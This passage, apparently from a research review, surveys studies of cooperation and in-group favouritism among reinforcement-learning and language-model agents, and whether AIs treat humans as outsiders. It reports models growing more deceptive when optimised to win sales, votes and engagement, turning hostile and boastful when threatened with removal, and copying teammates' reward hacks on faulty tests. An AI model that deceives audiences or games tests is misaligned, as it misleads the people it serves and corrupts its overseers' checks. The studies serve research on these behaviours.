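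Language models start out more cooperative, but *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas makes them opportunistic. Training that took the other player's learning into account raised joint payoffs and still protected the models from greedy opponents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents that learned to influence their opponents steered them into cooperating in some games but into being exploited in others.

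### Agents that share rewards with a team

Group membership did matter in an experiment reported in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022). Twenty-five agents, divided into five teams, played the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. An agent could see which team its partner belonged to, but not which member it was. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. The researchers varied how much of an agent's reward came from its own payoff, its team's average and the whole population's average.

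An agent whose reward is its team's average has, in effect, α = 1 and γ = 0. Its team gains 4 in total when it cooperates with a teammate and loses 1 when it cooperates with an outsider. When partners were equally likely to come from any team, almost every agent learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates, and kept doing so despite the loss to its team. Radke and colleagues suspect that sharing rewards evened out the consequences of single actions, and that success with teammates strongly reinforced cooperation in general.

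This is the most direct evidence so far that behaviour can have a wider scope than the reward that produced it, but it is limited. The experiments varied how much agents gave up by cooperating and how often teammates met, and agents with a pure team reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine combinations. The teams also weren't rivals, because no team gained when another lost. And since the reward slightly favoured defecting against outsiders, a training method that detected small differences more reliably might have taught agents to do so.

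Radke and colleagues also had six agents play Cleanup in three pairs. When each agent's reward was the average for all six, four agents usually cleaned the river and only two picked apples. When rewards depended mainly on the pair, two cleaned and four picked. Everyone did better with this narrower reward, and the population as a whole earned about 30 percent more, because agents could divide the work more efficiently. The agents that cleaned helped the other pairs as well as their own partners.

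Team rewards work less well in large teams. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, found that teams of two to four tended to learn best. In a large team, an agent's actions barely change the team's average reward, so the agent can't tell which of its actions helped. Developers who reward large groups of AIs only for their collective results may therefore have trouble teaching them to cooperate, even within the group.

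Developers can set how much an agent values each partner's payoff, instead of grouping agents into teams. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave 64 agents different artificial genotypes, each with six genes. An agent's reward included each partner's payoff, multiplied by the share of genes the two had in common. The agents learned to cooperate only with partners whose share of common genes was above a threshold, as Hamilton's rule predicts. For example, if cooperating gives the partner twice what the agent gives up, the two must share at least four of their six genes. One agent can then cooperate with two others that defect against each other. But the researchers wrote the reward that determined the scope of cooperation, so the experiment doesn't show which scope would evolve on its own.

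Selection can limit altruism to insiders without such a reward. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated neural-network agents that reproduced and died. Where infants had trouble surviving alone, parents evolved to feed them to their own detriment. This depended on agents recognising kin and on relatives staying close together. As with Hammond and Axelrod's coloured agents, help went to insiders without any war, although here the insiders were family.

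### Two teams of language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) used prompts to put language models in rival teams. They tested whether repeated dealings and rivalry between groups promote cooperation better together than separately, as Efferson and colleagues had proposed for people. Six agents, all running on the same model, played matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the model. Every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it.

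There were three kinds of tournament:

| Tournament | Opponents of each agent | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | the five other agents, with no teams | the highest personal score |
| Team rivalry | the three members of the other team | the highest group score |
| Both combined | three members of the other team and two teammates | the highest group and personal score |

Tonini and Galke ran each tournament five times with each of three small open models. The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative, with the share for the first round of a match in brackets:

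| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.26) | 0.32 (0.39) |
| Phi4 | 0.21 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.29) | 0.43 (0.43) |
| Cogito | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.59 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.65) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly with teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that an external enemy increases cooperation within a group. But agents played teammates in 6 of the 15 matches in the combined tournament and in none in the rivalry tournament. Average cooperation could therefore have been higher in the combined tournament even if agents treated outsiders the same way in both.

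The goals also differed. According to the prompt, each player gets 3 points if both choose action a (cooperate) and 1 point if both choose action b (defect). If they choose differently, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent trying to maximise its group's points should always cooperate with a teammate, because cooperating brings the group 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. Against the rival team, defecting always improves its group's lead in that round. A model that followed its instructions would therefore favour insiders, whether or not it cared about anyone.

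The tournaments did not fully separate repeated play from rivalry either, because matches in the rivalry tournament could also last several rounds. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same goal and opponents in every tournament and change only whether the teams compete.

The prompt hid the opponent's identity and team until the second round, so an agent couldn't deliberately favour a teammate in the first. This makes the first-round results look like better evidence of general goodwill. But cooperating at first may have been a sensible gamble in the combined tournament, because two of the five possible opponents were teammates and more rounds could follow.

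The paper's description of the game also contains a mistake. Its payoff table gives each player 0 points if both defect, and −1 to a player who cooperates with a defector, but the prompt gives 1 and 0 for the same outcomes. An example of the match history given to the models agrees with the prompt. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas, but mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points more than mutual defection in the table and only 2 more in the prompt. This discrepancy makes it harder to compare the rates of cooperation with those in other studies.

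Cogito does not fit the theory. It cooperated most in the rivalry tournament, where all its opponents were outsiders, and its treatment of insiders and outsiders differed least. It also answered questions about the rules and the state of the game less accurately than the other models. Tonini and Galke suggest that it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically. If they are right, Qwen3 and Phi4 may have shown favouritism because they worked out what their instructions rewarded.

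The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, and no agent reproduced. The agents could use the history of earlier matches, but nothing from the tournament would have carried over into a new conversation that did not mention teams. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to a description of rivalry, whereas Efferson and colleagues' theory is about what evolves after many generations of it.

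### Debating for survival

A prompt can also make models compete as individuals. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four of the leading models of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debate a series of tasks. In some debates, the prompt told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A language model then rated their contributions for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and attacks on others, behaviors the researchers call over-competition. In some debates, a fair judge also commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

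| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a factual answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research question | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essay | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat increased over-competition most in the two tasks without a single correct answer. Boasting was the most common form, followed by inflammatory language and attacks. The factuality score of the persuasive essays also fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and 81 percent of the debates drifted off topic, compared with 15 percent without the threat.

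The fair judge reduced over-competition in all three tasks and raised the factuality of the essays to 0.36. In the factual task, however, accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10 with the judge present. Ma and colleagues think the judge may have discouraged the speculative guesses that the task requires. A judge that favoured particular agents regardless of quality made the models more prone to flattery.

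In these debates, language models became hostile in tone when the prompt made others' success a threat to them. This hostility may not reflect a preference for rivals to do badly, since attacking a rival's proposal could help an agent win. Every agent competed alone, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would protect a teammate.

### When winning changes the models

A competition's effects are more likely to last if its results change the agents. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. They measured how the models' messages changed as they became more successful:

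| Setting | Gain for the model | Change in its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful. It supports Hendrycks's worry that market competition can favour AIs that only seem to serve people well. The deception harms the audience rather than the rival, so competition can hurt third parties without producing any wish to harm them. But the models had no teammates, and the results don't show that the models came to care less about the audience. They may only have learned which messages succeed.

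Selection can also act on strategies while the underlying models stay the same. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents imitated successful strategies. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games studied. In groups of four, selection between groups preserved more cooperation in two of the games, which involved paying for a public good and sharing a limited resource. Choi and Bowles likewise found less altruism in larger groups. But we can't infer from greater cooperation within a group how its members would treat outsiders.

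It can be hard to tell whether selection caused such changes, because a model may tend to rewrite strategies in a particular direction whether or not the best ones survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not increase reliably among those running on Gemini 1.5, and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. To separate the effect of selection from the model's own tendencies, the paper's market experiment included a condition with no selection. Any study of parochialism in language models would need one too.

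### Training in competing groups, then meeting outsiders

No published study seems to have trained agents in competing groups and then tested how they treat outsiders once the competition is over. Researchers would need such a study to find out whether competition between groups limits the scope of an AI's values.

This kind of training is common. Rosseau and colleagues mention AI teams that learned to play capture the flag, hide-and-seek and the strategy game Dota 2, in which they beat the world champions. In these games one team's gain is the other's loss, so an agent cannot help an opponent without hurting its own team. Researchers wanted to know how well the agents played and had little reason to check whether they would help a former opponent afterwards.

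Language models now learn from similar games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a small model trained on three games in which players have hidden roles. Training raised its win rate from 57 to 81 percent on those games, and from 40 to 54 percent on games it had not trained on. So some of its social skill carried over to new games, but a higher win rate is consistent with any value of γ. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes tests in which a trained team meets an unfamiliar one, but the two teams are still opponents.

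Other studies have tested what agents do after training that did not involve competing groups. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) had agents choose partners in populations where a visible trait was linked to how suitable a partner was. The agents learned to judge partners by the trait even though they could have used more relevant information. All of them were still substantially biased after training, though less so if the training population had been less biased or if they had a form of memory. An agent that relies on a team's badge in the same way might keep favouring agents that wear it after the badge no longer matters.

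*Social Priors* (2026) shows that training can also change how language models treat strangers. In one test, a model could send money to an unfamiliar person who might send some back. The model OLMo sent $3.40 on average after prosocial training, compared with $2.30 before training and $1.10 after antisocial training. It predicted slightly smaller returns after prosocial training than after antisocial training, so higher expectations can't explain the difference. When models could simply give money away, those with prosocial training also gave more on average to someone using an AI assistant, though results for antisocial training varied widely between training runs.

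These studies suggest that both discrimination and general generosity can outlast the training that produced them. Radke and colleagues' agents cooperated with other teams, but they were still training with those teams, which had never been their rivals. Training on teams that keep changing might prevent agents from becoming attached to a fixed group. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) uses such training, with new teams in every game and agents unsure how much they share rewards with each of the others. But this training was meant to produce reciprocity and alliances, and agents that form alliances may still exclude anyone who has nothing to offer.

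## Language-model agents sorted into arbitrary groups

Several researchers have sorted already trained language models into groups with meaningless names and recorded whom the models favour. None of them trained the models further while they were in those groups, so the results show only what dispositions the models have before any such training.

Language models pick up the group bias in human writing. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared what models and people wrote about insiders and outsiders. In 44 models the bias toward insiders was statistically the same as the human average, and in 42 the hostility to outsiders was similar to the human level. Models further trained to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders but no less partial to insiders. However, a model that writes hostile sentences about outsiders may still treat them well.

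### Favouritism that costs nothing

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had 20 agents interact for 500 turns. Half were in a group called Kappa and half in one called Tilon. At each turn, an agent met a random partner and chose an action, such as a compliment, an offer to cooperate, gossip or criticism. A program kept a score of how much each agent trusted every other agent.

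All six models, which were fairly small, aimed more of their friendly actions at insiders when the prompts showed the group names. Agents treated both groups alike when the names were hidden. With the names visible, outsiders mostly got neutral responses instead of friendly ones, and criticism and gossip did not increase.

In another version, agents could use the two most valuable actions only twice in every ten of their turns. Theories of conflict over scarce resources predict more favouritism under such a limit, but Lee found no significant increase in any model. The limit also left agents with fewer valuable actions to distribute unevenly, so this is a weak test of those theories.

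Group labels also affect whose answers models adopt. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 percent of the time when there were no groups, 16.4 percent when the others belonged to the model's own colour group, and 4.2 percent when they belonged to the other group. Being in the other group therefore reduced the participants' influence more than being in the same group increased it. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rates were 6.7, 8.0 and 4.8 percent, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 12.2 to 3.2 percentage points.

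Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put models from different developers in groups and asked them to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. Agents gained nothing by siding with their own model family. They formed no factions without labels, but when they could see each other's model family, they split along family lines and the groups' success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. When the researchers shuffled the family names, the factions matched the false names, and arbitrary colour labels also produced factions.

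Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used less arbitrary groups in *Truth or Tribe*. They gave each model a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and showed it answers from one peer with a similar persona and one with a different persona. On a set of difficult exam questions, with the two peers' personas as far apart as possible, GPT-4o got 53 percent right when both peers were wrong, 58 percent when only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87 percent when only the similar peer was right. Hiding the peers' personas reduced the favouritism, as did telling the model to ignore similarity.

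Personas carry information, however, so a model playing an engineer may have good reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question. When Lei and colleagues showed GPT-4o a single peer's wrong answer to these questions, it adopted the answer 38 percent of the time when the peer was similar and 31 percent when the peer was dissimilar.

We can learn little about α and γ from experiments on belief and agreement, because an agent can trust answers from its own group more and still care equally about everyone's payoffs. Lee's agents did hand out benefits, but they gave up nothing by giving a compliment.

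### Letting agents keep the points

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents a reason to withhold points. Most experiments used societies of eight agents split into two groups, with names such as Blue and Gold that changed between societies. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded what the agent gave and received and which group everyone belonged to.

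Each agent then made a series of choices, with no memory of its previous ones. In the version without a stake, it again divided ten points between two others and got nothing itself. In the version with a stake, it could also keep points for itself. Chen ran these tests on 15 OpenAI models and repeated the most important ones on three Claude models. The tests used about 4,400 societies in all.

Favouritism here means the insider's points minus the outsider's. By changing one condition at a time, Chen could separate the effect of the group names from the effect of what had happened in the ten rounds:

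| Measure | How Chen calculated it |
|---|---|
| Label effect | favouritism with group names visible, minus favouritism with them hidden, both without the log |
| History effect | favouritism with the log and group names, minus favouritism with group names alone |
| Transfer to strangers | the history effect when both recipients are newcomers who have not yet dealt with anyone |

On gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the label effect in the costless version was 6.23 points, about the difference between an even split and one of 8 to 2. Ten rounds of history added only 0.42. When the agent could keep points, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77. Most of the other models changed in the same direction:

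| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, with a stake | History effect, costless | History effect, with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
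| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When there was a stake, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect generally grew with the number of rounds, though on some models it peaked after only two. It also extended to strangers on 13 of the 15 models. On gpt-4.1-mini, the effect on newcomers was 3.49 points, almost as large as on familiar agents.

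Chen attributes the small history effects in the costless version to a ceiling, because a model that already gives nearly everything to the insider can't favour it much more. This explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra, whose label effect was 9.57, better than gpt-4.1-mini, which was still almost 4 points below the ceiling.

When agents have a stake, labels may matter more than the drop in the label effect suggests, because an agent can't favour anyone by more points than it gives away. One that keeps 8 points and gives the other 2 to the insider has a favouritism of only 2, although the outsider gets nothing. Without a history, models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average. In one test of the prompt's wording, an agent given the option to keep points kept about four and showed a label effect of about 2.6. If it would otherwise have split the remaining six evenly, the insider got about 4.3 points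 and the outsider 1.7, or 28 percent of what the agent gave away. When gpt-4.1-mini had no stake in the choice, the outsider's share was about 19 percent.

History also made nearly all the models more generous, which can inflate its measured effect on favouritism. Suppose an agent without a history gives 3 points to the insider and 1 to the outsider. If, with a history, it gives away all ten points in the same proportion, its favouritism rises from 2 to 5 without any change in how it compares the two. But Chen's next experiment reversed the direction of favouritism, which greater generosity alone could not do.

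### When the agent's group favours the other side

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In some, each group favoured itself. In others, everyone split evenly, or the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth kind set an individual's record against the group's: each group favoured itself in general, but the insider in the final choice had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism with a stake and with the group names hidden at the moment of choice:

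| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
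| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even-handed history, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. After a history in which the agent's own group had favoured the other side, all 18 models gave more to the outsider. Seeing a few rounds of the opposite behaviour should not have reversed a strong built-in preference for insiders so completely. The small positive scores after even-handed histories could still reflect a slight preference in some models.

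Chen concludes that agents conform to the conduct they have observed. They could instead be repaying those who gave them points, or expecting insiders to repay them. To find out whose conduct mattered, Chen also showed agents only their own past choices from a history in which each group had favoured itself. Most models still favoured the insider by about 5 points or more. This is hard to explain as repayment, because the agents hadn't seen what anyone had given them. It also suggests that conformity to the group doesn't fully explain the favouritism, since language models tend to continue any pattern they are shown, including one in their own choices.

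### Names, labels and individual records

An agent that can't see the group names may still work out a recipient's group from the recipient's name, for example if the log shows that A3 was in the Gold group. Chen therefore gave the two recipients new names but left the old ones in the log. When the group names were also hidden, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the group names were visible, the new names made almost no difference in 11 of the models and shifted favouritism by at most 1.4 points in the other four.

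So an agent needs either a familiar name or a group label to connect a recipient with what it has seen. The label lets it apply the group's customs to a stranger. When agents changed groups, those on 14 of 15 models favoured a stranger from the new group over one from the old.

An individual's record can outweigh group membership. When the insider had been stingy and the outsider generous, 11 of the OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Showing the group names again shifted some mid-sized models back toward the insider. On gpt-4.1, favouritism toward the insider rose from −1.6 to 0.5.

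### Models that began by splitting evenly

In societies with real histories, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed to have no favouritism, and Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But when Chen showed each model an invented history in which each group favoured itself, favouritism rose to 5.6 points for Astra and 5.7 for Sonnet. Astra's fairness had sustained itself because all the agents in a society ran on the same model and began by splitting evenly, so they never saw anyone take sides.

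The agents' behaviour also depended on whose conduct they saw. When Astra saw only invented examples of its own favouritism, it barely followed them (0.2 points), but it followed other agents' favouritism almost fully (5.0). A population of such agents could be even-handed until someone introduced a different custom.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, because it copied generosity to outsiders but largely did not copy favouritism. It gave more to outsiders when its own group had done so, and it rewarded a generous outsider, but after a history of favouritism it favoured the insider by only 0.8 points. Something in its training evidently limits what it imitates, though Chen's experiments can't show what.

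### Attacks from outside and betrayal from within

Chen tested whether attacks by outsiders strengthen favouritism, as one might expect from Choi and Bowles's model, which links favouritism to conflict between groups. Chen added five rounds to the agents' logs in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agents' own group. The attacks had no general effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 on gpt-5.1.

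Betrayal by insiders had a clearer effect. In these logs, two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Agents running on 12 of the 15 models then gave much less even to insiders who had taken no part. They usually kept 8 or 9 points for themselves rather than giving them to outsiders.

If agents follow the group's conduct, a public reprimand from the rest of the group should repair the damage better than amends by the two culprits, and it did. On gpt-5.6-terra, favouritism toward insiders was later 2.3 points if nothing further happened, 6.1 if the culprits apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group reprimanded them. Chen also expected that an insider sharing a prize with the group would make agents more generous to all insiders, but the agents changed only how they treated the sharer. Chen suggests that agents infer a custom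 from repeated behaviour and not from a single act.

### Limits of the experiment

In some models, the history effect depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 on gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on gpt-4o, so one of the headline results disappears when only the prompt's style changes. Nine stronger models kept an effect above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those models.

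The effective sample is also much smaller than the 3.3 million model calls. Agents in the same society share a history, so Chen rightly treats each society as one observation, leaving only four to eight observations per model and condition. That is enough to detect a 10-point reversal but not to measure small differences between models. Fifteen of the 18 models came from one company, and the Claude tests were less extensive.

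It's also unclear how much the points matter to a language model. They can't be exchanged for anything, and in a test on gpt-4.1-mini the effects were proportionally about the same with 4 coins as with 100. The models clearly respond to the option of keeping points, but they may be acting out what a person with something to lose would do. Agents could also withhold points from an outsider but couldn't give up their own points to take any away, so the experiment can't distinguish a γ of zero from a negative one.

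### Cheating that spreads between agents

If models conform to what they observe, they should also do so in conduct unrelated to favouring a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

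When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which were marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The same model had the largest history effect in Chen's study.

Approval explains part of this. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a single line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 percent is still high, and when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat also shows agents how to write code that passes when every honest solution fails. This can't explain Chen's results, because agents don't need an example to give more points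 to an insider.

Vaid's study had no rival teams and did not test whether agents copy a cheat less readily from an outsider than from a teammate. The results therefore show that conduct spreads, but not that group membership affects whom agents copy. In the first experiment, lone agents were as likely to copy an unattributed snippet of code as one from an accepted teammate.

Claude Opus 5.5 again behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. It had also refused to copy favouritism in Chen's societies. These results suggest that developers can limit a model's conformity, but evidence from one model isn't enough to show how.

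### Conformity is not the product of group selection

Chen's results suggest that α and γ in current language-model agents depend on what the agents have seen others do, rather than on a fixed preference for insiders. The earlier studies, in which agents gave up nothing by favouring insiders, fit this explanation less well, because agents favoured their own group when they had only labels and no history. Models may have learned from human writing that groups usually favour their own, and rely on this when they have no other information.

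Training in competing groups might strengthen agents' readiness to copy members of their own group, replace it with a fixed preference, or teach them to ignore group names because only the score matters. The experiments give no reason to expect any one of these outcomes over the others.

They do show how an observer could mistake a custom for a value. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, without any teammates' work to look at. Of those that had seen no cheat on the first problem, 32 percent cheated on the second, compared with 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. Most of the tendency depended on the conversation and disappeared when a new one started, whereas a preference trained into the model's parameters would have remained.

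## Whether AI systems treat humans as outsiders

In Chen's and Vaid's experiments, agents largely copied the conduct they had seen. Every insider and outsider was an AI, but the boundary between AIs and people matters most for safety. Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs that cooperate with each other and neglect people. A model loyal to AIs would put more weight on another AI's welfare (α) than on a person's (γ).

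As far as anyone has reported, the language models in the studies below did not train in groups of AIs that competed with people, so the results can't test that prediction.

### Dividing points between agents and people

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents divide points between two others. Each agent ran on the small model gpt-4o-mini and played a pupil at a boarding school. It chose one of 13 columns, each of which set the amounts for the two recipients. Column 7 gave both the same amount, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the insider and less to the outsider. The agent got nothing from its own choice.

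In one version, the agents formed two groups of 32. In the other, all 64 were in one group, and the prompt stated that everyone in the other group was human. The researchers used three sets of payoffs:

| One column closer to the insider | Column 1 (insider, outsider) | Average column, outsiders are agents | Average column, outsiders are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| insider gains 2, outsider loses 4 | 12, −21 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
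| insider gains 1, outsider loses 1 | 18, 6 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| insider gains 4, outsider loses 2 | 19, −14 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 7.1. Agents therefore favoured members of their own group over other agents, even when this lowered the total points, but treated humans the same as members of their own group. The favouritism between groups of agents grew over repeated rounds.

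Wang and colleagues think that the models learned favouritism from human writing, and that a separate norm about how to treat people restrains it. The experiment doesn't test where the favouritism or the norm came from. Role-play could explain much of the favouritism, because a model playing a schoolchild may act out a child's loyalty to classmates. One agent justified giving an insider 19 points and an outsider −14 by saying it wanted to support a classmate. Mentioning humans may have interrupted the role-play and made the model behave like an assistant again. It's also unclear whether an agent playing a pupil saw other AIs as members of its own group.

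The agent's restraint depends on its belief that the other party is human, and Wang and colleagues showed that manipulating this belief brings the favouritism back. If the models weighted outsiders and insiders equally, doubt about who the outsiders were would make no difference.

### Whose wrong answers models follow

In the colour-group experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models saw other participants agree on a wrong answer. In another version, the researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and human participants, and those who gave the wrong answer were either all AIs or all humans. The questions came from nine sets, which covered comparing the lengths of lines, school and university science, and logical deduction.

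The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, compared with 13.3 percent when the participants had no labels:

| Boundary | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |

The models followed other AIs significantly more than they followed unlabelled participants, but they did not follow humans significantly less, although they gave less weight to the other two kinds of outsiders. The distinction between AIs and humans made less than half as much difference as the distinction between two meaningless colours.

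Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers reward models for deferring to people, and this training may cancel the usual tendency to discount outsiders. Alternatively, the models may already have treated unlabelled participants in a study as human, in which case the label added no information. The first explanation would resemble the norm that Wang and colleagues propose, but the second does not require models to treat people specially.

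The extra trust in AIs may not be loyalty either, since a model may expect an AI to know more science than a random participant does. In another version, the researchers labelled the participants as safety-aligned or not, but didn't say which group the model belonged to. The models adopted the wrong answer 19.6 percent of the time when it came from participants labelled safety-aligned and 6.2 percent when it came from the others. A label that marks someone as more or less reliable can therefore have a larger effect than the label "AI", even when it doesn't place the model in either group. When the models reasoned step by step, the difference between AIs and unlabelled participants was no longer significant.

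### A taste for text written by AI

Models may also favour AIs when they aren't told which texts AIs wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five models wrote their own versions. The same five models then compared one human and one AI text about the same item, without being told who wrote each, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. They saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

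For comparison, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice, with six of them judging each type of text. The table shows how often each side picked the item with the AI's description:

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

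Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for AI-written text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's preference for the same text, since both might prefer the AI's text if it were better. By that measure the bias is large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only six people judged each type of text, so the comparison is weak evidence.

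In the letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that models may be responding to superficial features of style rather than to who wrote the text, and suspected that some of the human texts were less polished. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. But they accepted that their results could reflect a preference for "stylistic regularities" of AI text. They added that people would suffer the same harm either way. For example, a seller who writes her own advertisement loses the sale whether the buyer's AI favors text because an AI wrote it or because of its style.

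The cause still matters for predicting what models will do when style doesn't reveal whether a human or an AI wrote a text. If models were loyal to their own kind, they might like their own text best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. After allowing for differences in how appealing each model's text is and how readily each model chooses AI text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

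Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the figures from public data. The paper also reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. This would lead models to favor one another's prose without any loyalty to other AI systems.

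However, a shared taste is also what we would see if models were loyal to AIs in general, so Żatuchin's result rules out only a sizeable loyalty to one's own model. Separating style from loyalty requires changing the author's name while leaving the text alone. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Then they asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a given style. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's passage:

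| Labels on the passages | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

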